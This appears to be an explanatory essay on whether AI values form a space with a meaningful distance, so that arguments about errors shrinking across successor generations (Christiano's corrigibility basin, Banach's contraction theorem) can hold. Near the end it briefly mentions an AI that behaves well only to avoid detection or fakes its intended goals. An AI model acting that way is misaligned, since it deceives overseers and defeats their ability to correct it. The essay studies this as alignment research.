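# Whether AI values form a space with a meaningful distance for contraction arguments

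## What a contraction argument about AI values claims

A contraction argument about AI values is an argument that errors in an AI system's values shrink each time the system helps to design or train its successor. Here, a system's values are whatever it acts to bring about, whether or not anyone wrote them down as goals. If such an argument holds, the builders of the first system only have to get its values close enough to right for later generations to correct the remaining error. If it fails, the initial error may persist or grow in later systems that have far more power to act on it.

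The term "contraction" comes from mathematics, where it means a rule that brings every pair of points closer together by at least a fixed factor. A theorem from the 1920s guarantees that repeating such a rule leads to a single point, which the rule leaves unchanged. The theorem requires a distance between points. That distance is clear enough for cities or temperatures but not for values, and the best-known forms of the argument never specify one.

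### The basin claim

The informal version goes back to Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017). Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses "corrigible" broadly to describe a system that helps its overseers check whether they built it correctly, fix it if they didn't, stay informed about what it does, and keep control of it.

Christiano argues that an agent that builds another agent will generally want the new one to share its own preferences. If the first agent has a distorted copy of its overseer's preferences, the successor inherits the distortion and perhaps gains more. A corrigible agent instead tries to build successors that share the *overseer's* preferences. It can do this before it knows those preferences well, because even a rough model of a person is enough to predict that the person would like the model to improve. A neighbourhood of starting preferences therefore leads to the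 same place. Christiano describes this as "a broad basin of attraction towards acceptable outcomes".

A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a process ends in the same final state. The Santa Fe Institute's *When is a basin of attraction like an octopus?* (2021) gives the simple example of a swinging pendulum, which comes to rest at its lowest point wherever it starts. Christiano compares a balance beam, which a system could fall off at any moment, with a ravine, where it can walk along the floor without much care. He applies the idea to chains of AI systems designing other AI systems, and to the gradual drift that might occur as people combine weaker systems into stronger ones. The system keeps correcting this drift unless the drift is big enough to destroy corrigibility.

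Other writers have also made this claim. Max Harms's *CAST* (2024) proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, arguing in part that almost-corrigible systems will help their creators make them more corrigible. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* describes a "flow through goal-space" towards full alignment and sets three conditions for it. The AI must be willing to change its own goals, the changes must aim at human values, and repeated changes must make net progress without leaving the basin.

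That last essay also concedes that a perfect end state may not exist, and claims that the argument needs only a way to tell which of two nearby designs is "closer to the optimum". That isn't enough to show that the designs approach the optimum, because a system's error can fall in every generation and still never get below some floor. If the error goes from 1 to 0.75 to 0.625 and so on down towards 0.5, each design is closer than the one before, but none gets more than halfway to the optimum.

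Christiano acknowledges that the argument is "not at all formal". He also grants that some changes he calls "small" would knock a mind out of the ravine, and he sees the task as designing agents whose *likely* successors stay in it. He also argues that if an agent cooperates with its overseer only because their long-term values happen to coincide, a slight divergence in values turns the two into adversaries. A gap in values that does no lasting damage in a corrigible agent could therefore be ruinous in this one. A measure of "close enough" has to include the agent's disposition to accept correction as well as its opinions about what is good.

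### Overseers with distorted values

The computer scientist Wei Dai replied that a human overseer and a corrigible AI together form an agent, whose preferences may be a distorted version of what the human would really value. (This assumes that people can be wrong about their own values, which Dai acknowledges is a substantive assumption.) The distortion might be a plain error, such as giving too much weight to a current ideology. It might also lie in the preferences that govern how a person's views change, such as a lack of interest in arguments against their present moral beliefs or a liking for advisers who confirm them. People may also blunder when AI gives them choices that nobody has faced before, about what experiences to have or how to modify themselves.

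Concluding that a corrigible AI is safe therefore seems to require a second basin, around the overseer's true values. Dai points out that this second basin, if it exists, would also help the rival approach of giving an AI human values directly, because small errors in those values would correct themselves too. That would remove much of Christiano's reason for preferring corrigibility.

One commenter guessed that the basin exists if people are careful, but that it is very thin along some dimensions and very thick along others. An AI that worked out values roughly as humans do, checking its reasoning against its current best idea of what a mistake looks like, might remove mistakes faster than it added them. Dai doubted that humanity would be careful enough, since the effort going into the relevant philosophy amounted to no more than three full-time researchers, even on a deliberately high estimate.

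The qualification "thin in some dimensions" is serious because a high-dimensional basin can have a large volume and still exclude points a modest distance from its final state. Zhang and Strogatz (2021), in *Basins with tentacles*, studied a ring of identical coupled oscillators, a standard model of things that pull one another into rhythm. The ring can settle into many different patterns, each with its own basin. The basins are shaped like octopuses, with nearly all their volume in the tentacles and very little in the ball-like region around the final state. Oscillators aren't AI systems, and nobody has mapped a basin of values, but the example shows that a large basin doesn't guarantee that every start within a modest distance is safe.

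Alignment researchers have also disagreed about whether the number of dimensions is by itself a reason to doubt the basin. Sceptics argue that every extra dimension adds a direction in which drift might lead outward. Others reply that the dimensions aren't independent, so if a system corrects departures from corrigibility in general, one argument covers every direction. That seems right, but only for directions in which somebody, human or AI, can recognise a departure, and in most of Dai's examples the overseer can't.

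### The formal version

Let X be the set of value systems under consideration. A *metric*, or distance, on X assigns each pair x, y a number d(x, y) that is zero exactly when x and y are identical. It is also symmetric, so d(x, y) = d(y, x), and satisfies the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). A *pseudometric* is the same except that two different points may be at distance zero. For example, a distance based only on what systems do on a fixed battery of tests is a pseudometric, because two systems that behave the same on those tests are at distance zero even if they differ elsewhere.

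The *transmission map* T takes one generation's values to the next generation's. If the first system has values x₀, its successor has x₁ = T(x₀), the one after that has x₂ = T(x₁), and so on. Writing it this way already idealises a good deal, since it treats the successor's values as depending only on the predecessor's, by the same rule every time. Real developers change their data, their methods and their staff. (The argument can survive some of this. If each generation has its own map, but all the maps shrink distances by the same factor and leave the same point unmoved, convergence still follows.)

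A *fixed point* is a value system a with T(a) = a, so that each generation passes it on without alteration. T is a *contraction* if there is a number k, at least 0 and strictly below 1, such that for every pair x, y

d(Tx, Ty) ≤ k · d(x, y).

A space is *complete* if every sequence whose members eventually get arbitrarily close to one another converges to something in the space. The numbers above 0 and up to 1 aren't complete. Halving is a contraction on them with k = 0.5, but repeated halving gives a sequence that converges to 0, which isn't in the space. A space of AI values would be incomplete in the same way if a chain of successors could converge to something that isn't itself a possible set of values.

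The central theorem is that a contraction on a complete metric space has exactly one fixed point, and that applying the contraction repeatedly converges to that point from any starting point. Stefan Banach proved it in his 1920 thesis, published in 1922. Conrad's *The Contraction Mapping Theorem* gives a short proof.

Each step is at most k times as long as the one before it, so d(xₙ, xₙ₊₁) ≤ kⁿ · d(x₀, x₁). By the rule about detours, the distance from xₙ to any later member of the sequence is at most the sum of the steps in between, and that sum is never more than

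(kⁿ + kⁿ⁺¹ + kⁿ⁺² + …) · d(x₀, x₁) = kⁿ/(1 − k) · d(x₀, x₁).

Since k is below 1, this goes to zero as n grows. The sequence is therefore Cauchy, and because the space is complete, it converges to a limit a. Contractions send nearby points to nearby points, so T(xₙ) approaches T(a). T(xₙ) is xₙ₊₁, which also approaches a, so T(a) = a. If b is also a fixed point, then d(a, b) = d(T(a), T(b)) ≤ k · d(a, b), which is possible only if the distance is zero, so b = a.

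If k = 0.8 and the first system is at distance 1 from the fixed point, the error is at most 0.8 after one generation, 0.64 after two and about 0.33 after five. It takes 21 generations to guarantee an error below 0.01. With k = 0.99 the theorem still applies, but the bound is 0.95 after five generations and takes 69 generations to halve. Whether self-correction happens soon enough to matter therefore depends on the size of k, which cannot be inferred from the claim that a basin exists.

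The distance does work in nearly every premise:

1. "Close enough" is a claim about the starting error, d(x₀, a).
2. The shrinkage factor k is a bound on a ratio of distances. A change of units leaves it alone, since the units cancel. A change that stretches some parts of the space more than others does not.
3. Completeness belongs to the space together with its distance, so the same set of value systems can be complete under one distance and incomplete under another.
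4. "The error becomes negligible" means that d(xₙ, a) goes to zero. Anyone who hears this as "the system becomes safe" has assumed that small distances go with small harms, which is no part of the theorem.

A pseudometric also weakens the conclusion. The chain is only guaranteed to settle up to differences that the pseudometric counts as zero, and those differences may keep changing forever.

### Weaker claims that are easy to mistake for contraction

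The claim that a stable set of values exists is much weaker than the claim that values converge. As Conrad notes, any continuous map from a closed interval to itself has a fixed point, but the map may not bring other points closer to it. For example, the rule x → 1 − x leaves 0.5 where it is but sends 0.3 to 0.7, then back to 0.3, and so on indefinitely. An AI lineage that behaved this way would alternate between two sets of values without getting closer to the stable one.

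Nor is it enough that every pair of points moves closer together. Cobzaş (2016), in *Fixed Points and Completeness in Metric and in Generalized Metric Spaces*, keeps two words apart here: a *contractive* map shrinks every distance by some amount, while a *contraction* shrinks them all by a common factor below 1. Conrad's example of the gap is x → x + 1/x on the numbers from 1 upward. It brings every pair closer together and has no fixed point at all. Starting from 1, the sequence runs 2, 2.5, 2.9, and after a hundred steps it has passed 14. By then each step is only about 0.07 long, and the steps go on shrinking, yet the sequence eventually passes any number you care to name. Somebody who watched only the change from one generation to the next would see values settling down. (In a compact space, which for ordinary Euclidean space means one that is bounded and contains its own edges, the weaker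 condition does guarantee convergence, though without any rate.)

"Basin" literally implies an attracting fixed point, but that doesn't guarantee contraction either. Repeatedly squaring a number that starts at 0 or above but below 1 takes it toward 0, so all those numbers lie in the basin of 0. But one squaring takes 0.9 and 0.99 to 0.81 and about 0.98, which are further apart than before. Starting above 1, even at 1.01, the numbers grow without limit, so two starting points on either side of 1 can be as close as you like and still end up far apart.

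Christiano presumably claimed contraction at most inside the corrigible region of the space of values, not over the whole space. Contraction over the whole space would send every starting point to the same fixed point, including an AI that cares only about making paperclips. It would also contradict the first step of the argument, that ordinary agents pass on their own preferences, because an agent that copies its preferences exactly is already a fixed point, and a contraction can have only one.

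A contraction argument can validly cover only part of a space. The cosine function, for example, is a contraction on the interval from 0 to 1, with k of about 0.84, though not on the whole number line. Conrad uses the contraction on that interval to show that repeated cosines converge. This kind of argument also requires that the map never lead out of the interval. For AI values, the corresponding requirement is that no generation leaves the basin, and much of Christiano's case depends on this.

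### Convergence to good values

Even if all these conditions hold, with a region, a distance and a k comfortably below 1, the theorem doesn't establish whether the fixed point is good. The process determines the fixed point, and a process that reliably amplified flattery would converge just as well.

One of Conrad's error estimates quantifies this worry. Let g be the values people ought to want the system to have. If a system with exactly those values would produce a successor whose values are off by δ, then the fixed point lies within δ/(1 − k) of g. This bound is 5δ when k = 0.8 and 100δ when k = 0.99. When k is close to 1, a process that changes good values only slightly in any one generation can therefore still move them far from g over many generations.

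A toy case on the number line reaches the bound. Let good values be 0, and let each generation follow the rule x → 0.8x + 0.1. This is a contraction with k = 0.8, and its fixed point is 0.5. A bad first system, at 1, improves to 0.9, then 0.82, and ends near 0.5. A perfect first system, at 0, deteriorates to 0.1, then 0.18, and also ends near 0.5, even though the theorem holds.

Dai's reply implies that δ isn't zero if the overseers' values are distorted and the AI defers to them faithfully, because the overseers would pressure a system with the right values to change those values. Corrigibility may make the process converge well without moving the fixed point any closer to g.

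Jeremy Gillen raises a different worry in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. On Gillen's account, engineers, perhaps with the AI's help, move it toward corrigibility by finding and fixing faults; it doesn't move there by itself. This works for faults they can see. Gillen compares them to a shipbuilder who can test only on a lake but must deliver a ship that will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The shipbuilder soon fixes the leaks and the drag, but has no way to find the faults that don't show up on the lake. In the terms above, this is convergence in a pseudometric, because the visible error goes to zero while the rest stays where it was. Gillen concludes that iterative development is nearly certain to fail. That conclusion rests on rough estimates of how many hidden faults would remain and is open to dispute, but the point that testing and fixing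 can leave hidden faults in place doesn't depend on those estimates.

### Questions for the distance

Harms has since qualified the basin picture because the distance it relies on may not be well defined. One can measure the distance between possible minds by how much they differ in corrigibility or by how much the software would have to change to turn one into the other. These two measures need not agree, so a mind that is nearly corrigible might need an almost complete rebuild to become fully so.

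A shrinking distance between values is reassuring only if a small distance rules out large losses. Whether any such distance can do this is closely related to the older dispute over whether human value is fragile, meaning that leaving out one component could ruin the whole.

If the same chain of systems converges under one reasonable distance and diverges under another, then whether its values are stable depends partly on the choice of distance.

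Ben Goertzel has stated a contraction argument formally, and SAHOO, a framework for monitoring self-improving systems, assigns a drift index to real models. But to establish that the contraction factor k is below 1, someone would have to bound the ratio of distances for every pair of value systems in the region, including pairs that no lab has built.

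## What makes a distance between values meaningful

The contraction theorem holds for every distance that makes the space complete, however arbitrary the distance is. It would still hold if we set the distance between any two different value systems to 1, but it would be useless. A contraction must shrink that distance, and the only smaller distance is zero, so the only contractions would be processes that give every AI system the same successor values in a single step.

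So a contraction argument needs its distance to meet two conditions that the theorem doesn't require. The first, *invariance*, is that the distance depends on the values themselves, not on the units used to express them. The second, *relevance*, is that a small distance rules out a large loss.

### Invariance

The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the idea behind invariance in 1946. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) recounts that Stevens began from the fact that inches and centimetres represent length equally well, and concluded that people should use only statistics that don't depend on which of the two they pick. Later theorists extended this to numerical statements in general. They defined a statement as meaningful if replacing each scale in it with another permitted scale never changes whether it is true. This definition goes back to Suppes (1959) and Suppes and Zinnes (1963),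 and *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again* quotes it from a later summary by Roberts.

The permitted replacements depend on the kind of scale. Narens (1981) gives the usual definitions. On a ratio scale, such as length, you may multiply by any positive number. On an interval scale, you may also add a constant. On an ordinal scale, you may make any change that preserves the order.

Everyday temperature is an interval scale, so we can meaningfully compare differences between temperatures but not their ratios. The rise from 10°C to 20°C equals the rise from 20°C to 30°C, and in Fahrenheit both rises are 18 degrees. But 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50.

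Utilities, the numbers that economists and AI researchers use to represent preferences, also form an interval scale. Suppose an agent ranks gambles by their expected utility. If you replace each utility u with a·u + b, where a is positive, every gamble's expected utility changes in the same way, so the ranking stays the same. The agent therefore makes the same choices, and nobody could work out a or b from them.

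With only two outcomes, an agent can only favour one, favour the other or be indifferent. With three, preferences can also differ by degree. The table gives utilities for a human and two AI systems, P and Q, and repeats P's with every number doubled.

| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| System P | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| System Q | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| System P, doubled | 2 | 1 | 0 |

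If the distance between two agents is the largest gap between their utilities for any one outcome, P is 0.1 from the human and Q is 0.5 away. Doubling P's utilities changes none of its preferences, but it puts P at distance 1, so Q is now closer. "P's values are closer to the human's than Q's are" is true on one scaling and false on the other, so it fails the test. Doubling the human's own utilities likewise puts the human at distance 1 from themselves.

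If distance is measured by raw differences in utility, a map can also be a contraction without changing any preferences. Suppose the transmission map halves every utility from one generation to the next. Any two utility functions end up half as far apart, so the map is a contraction with k = 0.5. Its only fixed point is the function that assigns zero to everything, which represents complete indifference. Yet every generation has the same preferences as the one before. If human utilities were halved in the same way, a lineage of paperclip maximisers would go on maximising paperclips forever while its measured distance from human values halved each generation.

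Ratios of differences do survive rescaling. The quantity

(u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C))

is 0.6 for the human, 0.5 for P and 0.1 for Q, whichever scaling you use. It also has a plain meaning. The human is indifferent between getting B for certain and taking a gamble that yields A with probability 0.6 and C otherwise. P would switch at 0.5. The gap of 0.1 between them is therefore a real difference in what they would choose. Setting each agent's best outcome to 1 and its worst to 0 recovers exactly these numbers.

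That normalisation may just reintroduce the arbitrary choice. Dzhafarov, in *Empirical Meaningfulness, Measurement-Dependent Constants, and Dimensional Analysis*, observes that anyone can make a "meaningless" statement meaningful, so long as it is logically unambiguous, by writing out the constants in it that depend on the choice of scale. For example, "P is closer" passes the invariance test when rewritten as "P is closer when each agent's best outcome counts as 1 and its worst as 0". Dzhafarov seems right, which means that invariance is easy to achieve. The test requires people to state how they have normalised, but gives them no reason to prefer one normalisation to another.

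This choice can determine whether P or Q is closer to the human. Suppose there is a fourth outcome, D, which the human and Q both put at −9 on the original scales, while P puts it at −1. Nobody's preferences among A, B and C have changed. But if you normalise again, so that A is 1 and D is 0, the human's utilities for B and C become 0.96 and 0.9, P's become 0.75 and 0.5, and Q's become 0.91 and 0.9. P is now 0.4 from the human and Q only 0.05. Whether P or Q has the more human values therefore depends on whether the list of outcomes includes a catastrophe, and one would not want to leave that judgement to whoever writes the list.

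### Relevance

Let g be the right values, whatever they are, and let the *regret* of a system with values v be how much worse an outcome it brings about, judged by g, than the best it could have achieved. Scale regret so that 0 is the best achievable result and 1 is the worst. A distance d is relevant if there is a known number L such that, for every v in the region under discussion,

regret(v) ≤ L · d(v, g).

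With such a bound, a contraction becomes an argument about outcomes. If the fixed point is g itself, regret after n generations is at most L · kⁿ · d(x₀, g). If the fixed point is some other value system a, the triangle inequality gives

regret(xₙ) ≤ L · kⁿ · d(x₀, a) + L · d(a, g).

Only the first term shrinks over the generations. With k = 0.8 and a starting distance of 1, it falls below 0.1 after 21 generations if L is 10, and after 42 if L is 1,000. Making L a hundred times larger therefore only doubles the number of generations needed, which helps contraction arguments. But if a lies 0.01 from g, the second term stays at 0.1 when L is 10 and at 10 when L is 1,000, and a bound of 10 guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 1 anyway.

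At least one simple distance passes the test. Suppose d(v, g) is the largest gap between v and g on any outcome at all, with both suitably normalised, and call this gap ε. Let y be the outcome that the system likes best and z the outcome that is really best. The two scores for any outcome differ by at most ε, and the system likes y at least as much as z, so

g(y) ≥ v(y) − ε ≥ v(z) − ε ≥ g(z) − 2ε.

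The system loses at most twice its largest error, so L = 2. But to know this distance, you would have to know how far the system misjudges every outcome it could bring about, including those no human has thought of.

People can estimate something closer to an average error over a sample, which bounds regret much less tightly. A system choosing among a million possible outcomes might have utilities that are exactly right except that the best and worst outcomes are swapped. Its average error is two millionths, but if it chooses the outcome it rates highest, it gets the worst one, so its regret is 1. Under the average-error distance, L would therefore have to be at least 500,000, and this minimum grows with the number of outcomes.

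If the first AI system in a lineage greatly overrates 1,000 terrible outcomes, its successor 500, the next 250, and so on, the average error halves in each generation, as it would under a contraction. But a system that searches through every outcome will still find one of the overrated ones as long as any remain, so regret doesn't fall.

(For some distances between reward functions, researchers have proved regret bounds of the kind that relevance requires.)

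### How fragile value is

The debate over the "fragility of value", which alignment researchers have been having since 2009, is more or less about whether such a bound exists for human values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, claimed in *Value is Fragile* that a future will hold almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human morals reliably and in detail. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith collects the main examples in *An even deeper atheism*. An AI whose goals leave out boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. If its goals leave out contact with reality, it might put everyone in experience machines, and if they leave out consciousness, it might fill the universe with flourishing that nobody feels.

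Yudkowsky also gave a version that includes something like a distance. If someone starts mutating an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of what an AI creates from it "falls off rapidly". The distance here is the number of altered bytes.

In the terms above, value is fragile under a distance if L has to be enormous or doesn't exist. On the extreme view, any error loses everything, so regret would jump from 0 to nearly 1 as soon as the distance rose above zero, and no L could bound such a jump. Contraction arguments would also fail, because contractions typically reach their fixed point only in the limit, so every actual generation would still have some error and lose nearly everything.

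In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, doubts that small errors do so much harm. Grace points out that people would probably disagree somewhat even after unlimited reflection, and that the same person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. "Human values" therefore refers to a region rather than a single point. A future run by an AI with values inside that region would be no worse, in expectation, than one run by other people. (That could still be a large loss by your standards if you think a future run on other people's values would be far worse than one run on yours.) Grace calls the gap between an AI's values and human values d, and concludes that d needn't be zero but that nobody knows how small it has to be.

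Grace also objects that the examples show that value is lost when one of its components is set to zero, which is not much evidence about smaller changes. By the same reasoning, human faces are fragile, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. Someone drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, just as someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom. But a system that learns faces from photographs almost never leaves out the nose, and Grace expects the mistakes of a system that learns values from data to be as mild as those of the face-learning system.

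The analogy supports the claim that d may be small more than the claim that a small d is safe, because a face generator produces typical faces, while the worry is about a system that searches for the highest-scoring outcome it can find. When Grace made the same case in an earlier essay, a commenter suggested looking at the image that most strongly triggers a cat classifier. Researchers who simply optimise an image to make a network's neurons fire tend to get noise and meaningless high-frequency patterns, not a perfect cat. However, Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* reports that asking a current image model for the most cat-like image possible yields quite reasonable cats. Carlsmith leans towards the classifier kind of test but finds it unclear which is the better guide to what a system would do with its own concept of the good.

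The closest thing to a formal argument for fragility that Carlsmith has found is called "extremal Goodhart", after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Suppose a slightly wrong utility function correlates well with the true one over the familiar range of outcomes. An extreme optimiser searches a far larger range, where the correlation breaks down. There, a top score on the wrong function is no evidence of a high score on the true one. So we should expect the top-scoring outcome to be about as good as one chosen at random, and most random arrangements of matter are worthless.

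The argument depends almost entirely on the correlation breaking down completely. If the two functions stay within 0.01 of each other over the whole larger range, the bound derived above limits the loss to 0.02, however hard the optimiser searches. For the argument to work, the errors must be large somewhere the optimiser can reach. Carlsmith makes the related point that the argument's proponents need to explain much more fully when and why the correlation fails.

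Carlsmith also points out that the argument isn't specific to AI. It sets no limit on how small a difference in values can be, so it should apply between people too. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with experience machines, or with endless repetition of the best moment. If either of two classical utilitarians with slightly different conceptions of optimal pleasure could optimise the universe, they would presumably waste it by the other's values. You could accept this and trust only yourself, or even only your present self, since your values might shift a little by tomorrow. Carlsmith thinks instead that many people would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maximiser would. This is a judgement rather than a proof, but if it's right, some non-zero distances between values are survivable even under extreme optimisation. One reply is that people have far more in common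 with each other than with an AI, but someone would then have to show that the difference is big enough to matter.

Yudkowsky has since put less weight on the near-miss version. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, doesn't rely heavily on the old fragility thesis, because current methods are too poor to produce that kind of near miss. The danger described there is that some parts of an AI's goals come out roughly right on the training data but reach their maximum somewhere quite different from where the designers hoped. That can mean a small average error over the training data and a large error elsewhere, as in the example with a million outcomes.

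### Distance and dynamics

In reply to Grace's earlier essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote that the argument for fragility was always that "we don't even know what the relevant distance metric is", not that any gap between a description and the truth loses everything. Two outcomes that seem close together in human concepts may be far apart in an AI's internal representation of the world, and vice versa. Wentworth thought value may be quite robust when people measure distance in their own concepts, but he was sure it is fragile under many mathematically simple distances. The number of altered bytes is presumably one such distance, since changing a single character can reverse the meaning of a specification.

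Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, agreed with this but thought it left out how an AI acts on slightly wrong values, which also affects whether the future is bad. Turner defines fragility as how much the desirability of the final outcome changes, under a given set of dynamics, when you disturb a given starting point in certain ways. On this definition, someone who expects a single utility maximiser to take over quickly can call value fragile, while someone who expects many half-aligned systems under continuing human correction can call it robust. Both can be right, even if they agree on the distance between the values. Likewise, a recommender system with slightly wrong goals would do less damage in a society that already managed the effects of such systems well.

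The example with a million outcomes makes Turner's point exact. Replace the maximiser with a *quantilizer*, which chooses at random from, say, the top 1 per cent of options by its own ranking instead of taking the single best. If the average error over all the options is m, the average error over any 1 per cent of them is at most 100m. By the same reasoning as before, the quantilizer loses at most 200m compared with an equally mild system that has the right values. For a maximiser, which in effect chooses from the top millionth, the corresponding figure is 2,000,000m. With an average error of two millionths, that means a guaranteed loss of no more than 0.0004 in one case and no guarantee in the other. The values and the distance are identical, but L differs by a factor of 10,000. (Mildness has its own price, because even with perfect values a quantilizer usually misses the best outcome.)

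Wentworth replied that a distance can account for this context. He argued for asking about fragility separately so that one answer can be used in many scenarios. He therefore proposed asking under which distances value is fragile, rather than whether it is fragile, and then working out which distance suits a given scenario. If one AI takes over quickly, the relevant distance probably depends on what that AI treats as similar. If many AI-run companies compete, two outcomes might count as close when they are about equally profitable.

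Turner wondered whether the question still needed some dynamics to be well defined. The two eventually agreed on a formulation in which the true utility u and the perturbed utility u′ are functions of the state of the world, and the dynamics only constrain which states the system can reach. The question is then when a reachable state that maximises u′ also comes close to maximising u. Turner hadn't decided whether there were good theorems about this.

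Wentworth sketched a toy model of a possible answer. If the world moves a distance w from its best possible state, utility falls, to a first approximation, by ½λw², where the curvature λ is how sharply utility bends downward in the direction of the move. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, moving the world by 0.1 lowers utility by 0.5 in the steep direction and by 0.00005 in the shallow one. If the constraints allow movement only in directions that barely affect utility, every reachable state near the best one is almost as good. Value is fragile if they allow movement in the steep directions.

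The word "near" matters because an AI with slightly wrong values may not stay near the optimum. Suppose an error in the AI's utility function adds a slope of 0.1 in each direction, so that the AI maximises −½λw² + 0.1w. Its utility then peaks at w = 0.1/λ. In the steep direction the AI moves only 0.001 and loses 0.00005, while in the shallow direction it moves 10 and loses 0.5. Displacing the world gives the same two losses with the directions swapped. Which directions are fragile therefore depends on whether the disturbance is a displacement of the world or a change to the AI's utilities. This supports Turner's claim that fragility depends on how values are perturbed, and Wentworth's claim that you can state the dependence by saying precisely what the distance is between. Wentworth warned that the toy model has a very long list of problems.

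So a distance can account for the dynamics, but contraction arguments need one distance for the whole lineage, a requirement that doesn't arise in the general debate about fragility. If later systems search harder than earlier ones, or can reach more of the world, the distance that suits the first generation won't suit the tenth, and a gap that shrinks when measured by the first generation's distance may not shrink when measured by the tenth's.

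An AI also needn't maximise the values in question. Carlsmith points out that sorting unfamiliar pictures into cats and non-cats takes a less exact concept of a cat than creating the most cat-like image possible. Similarly, a system that rejects dishonest plans and then chooses among the rest on other grounds might have a slightly odd concept of honesty and still reject every dishonest plan that matters. Carlsmith concludes that corrigibility is probably less fragile than long-term goals, or at least less dangerously so, and says that nobody has argued for the opposite in similar detail. If that's right, the original basin argument, which concerns corrigible systems, may be able to use a much smaller L than an argument about systems that pursue human values directly.

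That isn't a bound. A filter fails badly if the system finds a harmful plan that technically passes it, and the harder a system searches for ways to reach its other goals, the more likely it is to find one. Carlsmith's comparison also doesn't cover a system that behaves well only to avoid detection. Grace makes the same exception, because a system that understands its situation and fakes the intended goals could have almost any values, so there is no reason to expect its d to be small.

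### The difficulty of specifying a distance

One alignment researcher, looking back on an abandoned project, warned that reducing a philosophical problem to "defining the appropriate distance function" is often an illusion of progress. The desired distance usually depends on what people value, so defining it is about as hard as solving the original problem. Wentworth's toy model illustrates this. Weighting each direction by its curvature gives a distance that tracks loss perfectly within the model, but the curvatures belong to the true utility function, and someone who knew them would already know a good deal about the values that the distance was supposed to help with.

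The same researcher described a failed attempt to define when two algorithms are conceptually similar. A small group worked instead on the equivalent question for mathematical proofs, which seemed easier. They reasoned that a small edit that leaves a proof valid shouldn't change its basic ideas, so all proofs connected by such edits should be similar. But suppose a theorem has a long proof, and somebody finds a one-line proof that uses completely different ideas. Adding that line to the end of the long proof is a small edit. You can then delete the long proof bit by bit, with a valid proof at every stage, until only the one-line proof is left. Values could drift the same way, so that each successor is a minor revision of its predecessor but the last is unrelated to the first.

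Image classifiers provided another example. Researchers made a classifier label a picture of a panda as a gibbon, with 99 per cent confidence, by adding a very faint pattern across the picture. To prove that a classifier has no such weakness, you first have to define a small change to an image. The obvious definition, in terms of colour values, doesn't match what people mean when they say that two images show the same thing, because a small change in colour values can turn a somewhat dog-like cat into what people see as a dog. The researcher also leafed through the *Encyclopedia of Distances*, which has over 700 pages. Most of the applied distances in it were the obvious choice given existing mathematical structure. The social sciences had little such structure, and hardly any of their distances made a vague concept clearer.

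Commenters objected that this shows only that distances are hard to write by hand, pointing out that face-recognition systems work well with a distance between faces that they learned from data. The researcher accepted the correction and narrowed the claim to *fully specified* distances, adding that people often fail to notice how hard those are to specify. Another commenter agreed that machine learning has had some success here, but thought that specifying a good distance isn't much easier than specifying a good objective, and doubted that more data alone would be enough.

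Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had made a similar case for learning in the debate over Grace's essay. Shah pointed out that simple hand-written rules for vision or speech would also be very fragile, but machine learning handles both well. Wentworth answered that a network can predict extremely well without sharing human judgements of similarity, and that sharing those judgements is what matters. Shah expected vision models trained on rich enough data to have roughly the human concept of a tree. Wentworth agreed about trees but not about values, because people can't say what the right distance between values is and so couldn't tell whether a system had learned it.

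Shah and Wentworth eventually found that they were answering different questions. Shah was predicting what will probably happen. Wentworth wanted something that engineers could verify, and compared the problem to building the world's largest bridge, where data on millions of existing bridges might be encouraging but nobody should build before simulating the new one. Shah's question matters at least as much for deciding how worried to be. But anyone who invokes the contraction theorem has to meet Wentworth's standard, because both k and L have to hold throughout the region. Training a distance on human judgements yields estimates of k and L only for the cases in the sample. It also builds in any mistakes that the judges share, so a lineage could converge on those mistakes while the learned distance to human values went to zero.

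## Distances between preference orderings and moral judgements

A ranking of outcomes records which of two outcomes an agent prefers but not by how much. Changing the scale of utilities can therefore change the distances between them but not the distances between rankings. This doesn't establish whether a distance between rankings also limits harm.

### Counting reversed pairs

The simplest distance between two rankings of the same outcomes is the number of pairs that they put in opposite orders. Statisticians call it the Kendall distance, after Maurice Kendall. For example, the distance between the rankings A, B, C and B, C, A is 2, because A is above both B and C in the first ranking and below both in the second, while B is above C in both. The Kendall distance is a metric. It satisfies the triangle inequality because if two rankings order a pair differently, any third ranking must differ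 from one of them on that pair.

Around 1960 the mathematicians John Kemeny and J. Laurie Snell gave an argument for counting pairs. They allowed ties, and set out four axioms for a distance between rankings:

1. It is a metric, and a detour through a third ranking adds nothing exactly when that ranking lies between the other two. (It lies between them if, on every pair, it agrees with one of them or ties two outcomes that they put in opposite orders.)
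2. Renaming the outcomes changes no distance.
3. If two rankings differ only in how they order one unbroken block of outcomes, the distance is the same as if those outcomes were the only ones.
4. The smallest distance between different rankings is 1.

Only one distance satisfies all four conditions. It adds 2 for each pair that the two rankings put in opposite order and 1 for each pair tied in only one ranking. Without ties, it is twice the Kendall distance.

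Under the third axiom, swapping the two best outcomes moves a ranking no further than swapping the two worst. But the top of the ranking matters far more for an agent that acts on its first choice.

Suppose an AI system ranks 100 outcomes exactly as it should, except that it puts the worst one first. This mistake reverses 99 of the 4,950 pairs, so the system's ranking is only 2% of the maximum distance from the right one. But if the system can bring about the outcome it ranks first, it brings about the worst one.

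The Kendall distance limits how bad a system's favourite outcome can be. If the favourite is tenth in the true ranking, the system must have reversed at least nine pairs to put it on top. So with m reversed pairs, the favourite is at worst number m + 1 in the true ranking. This is reassuring when m is 1 or 2, but 99 reversals are enough to make the worst of 100 outcomes the favourite.

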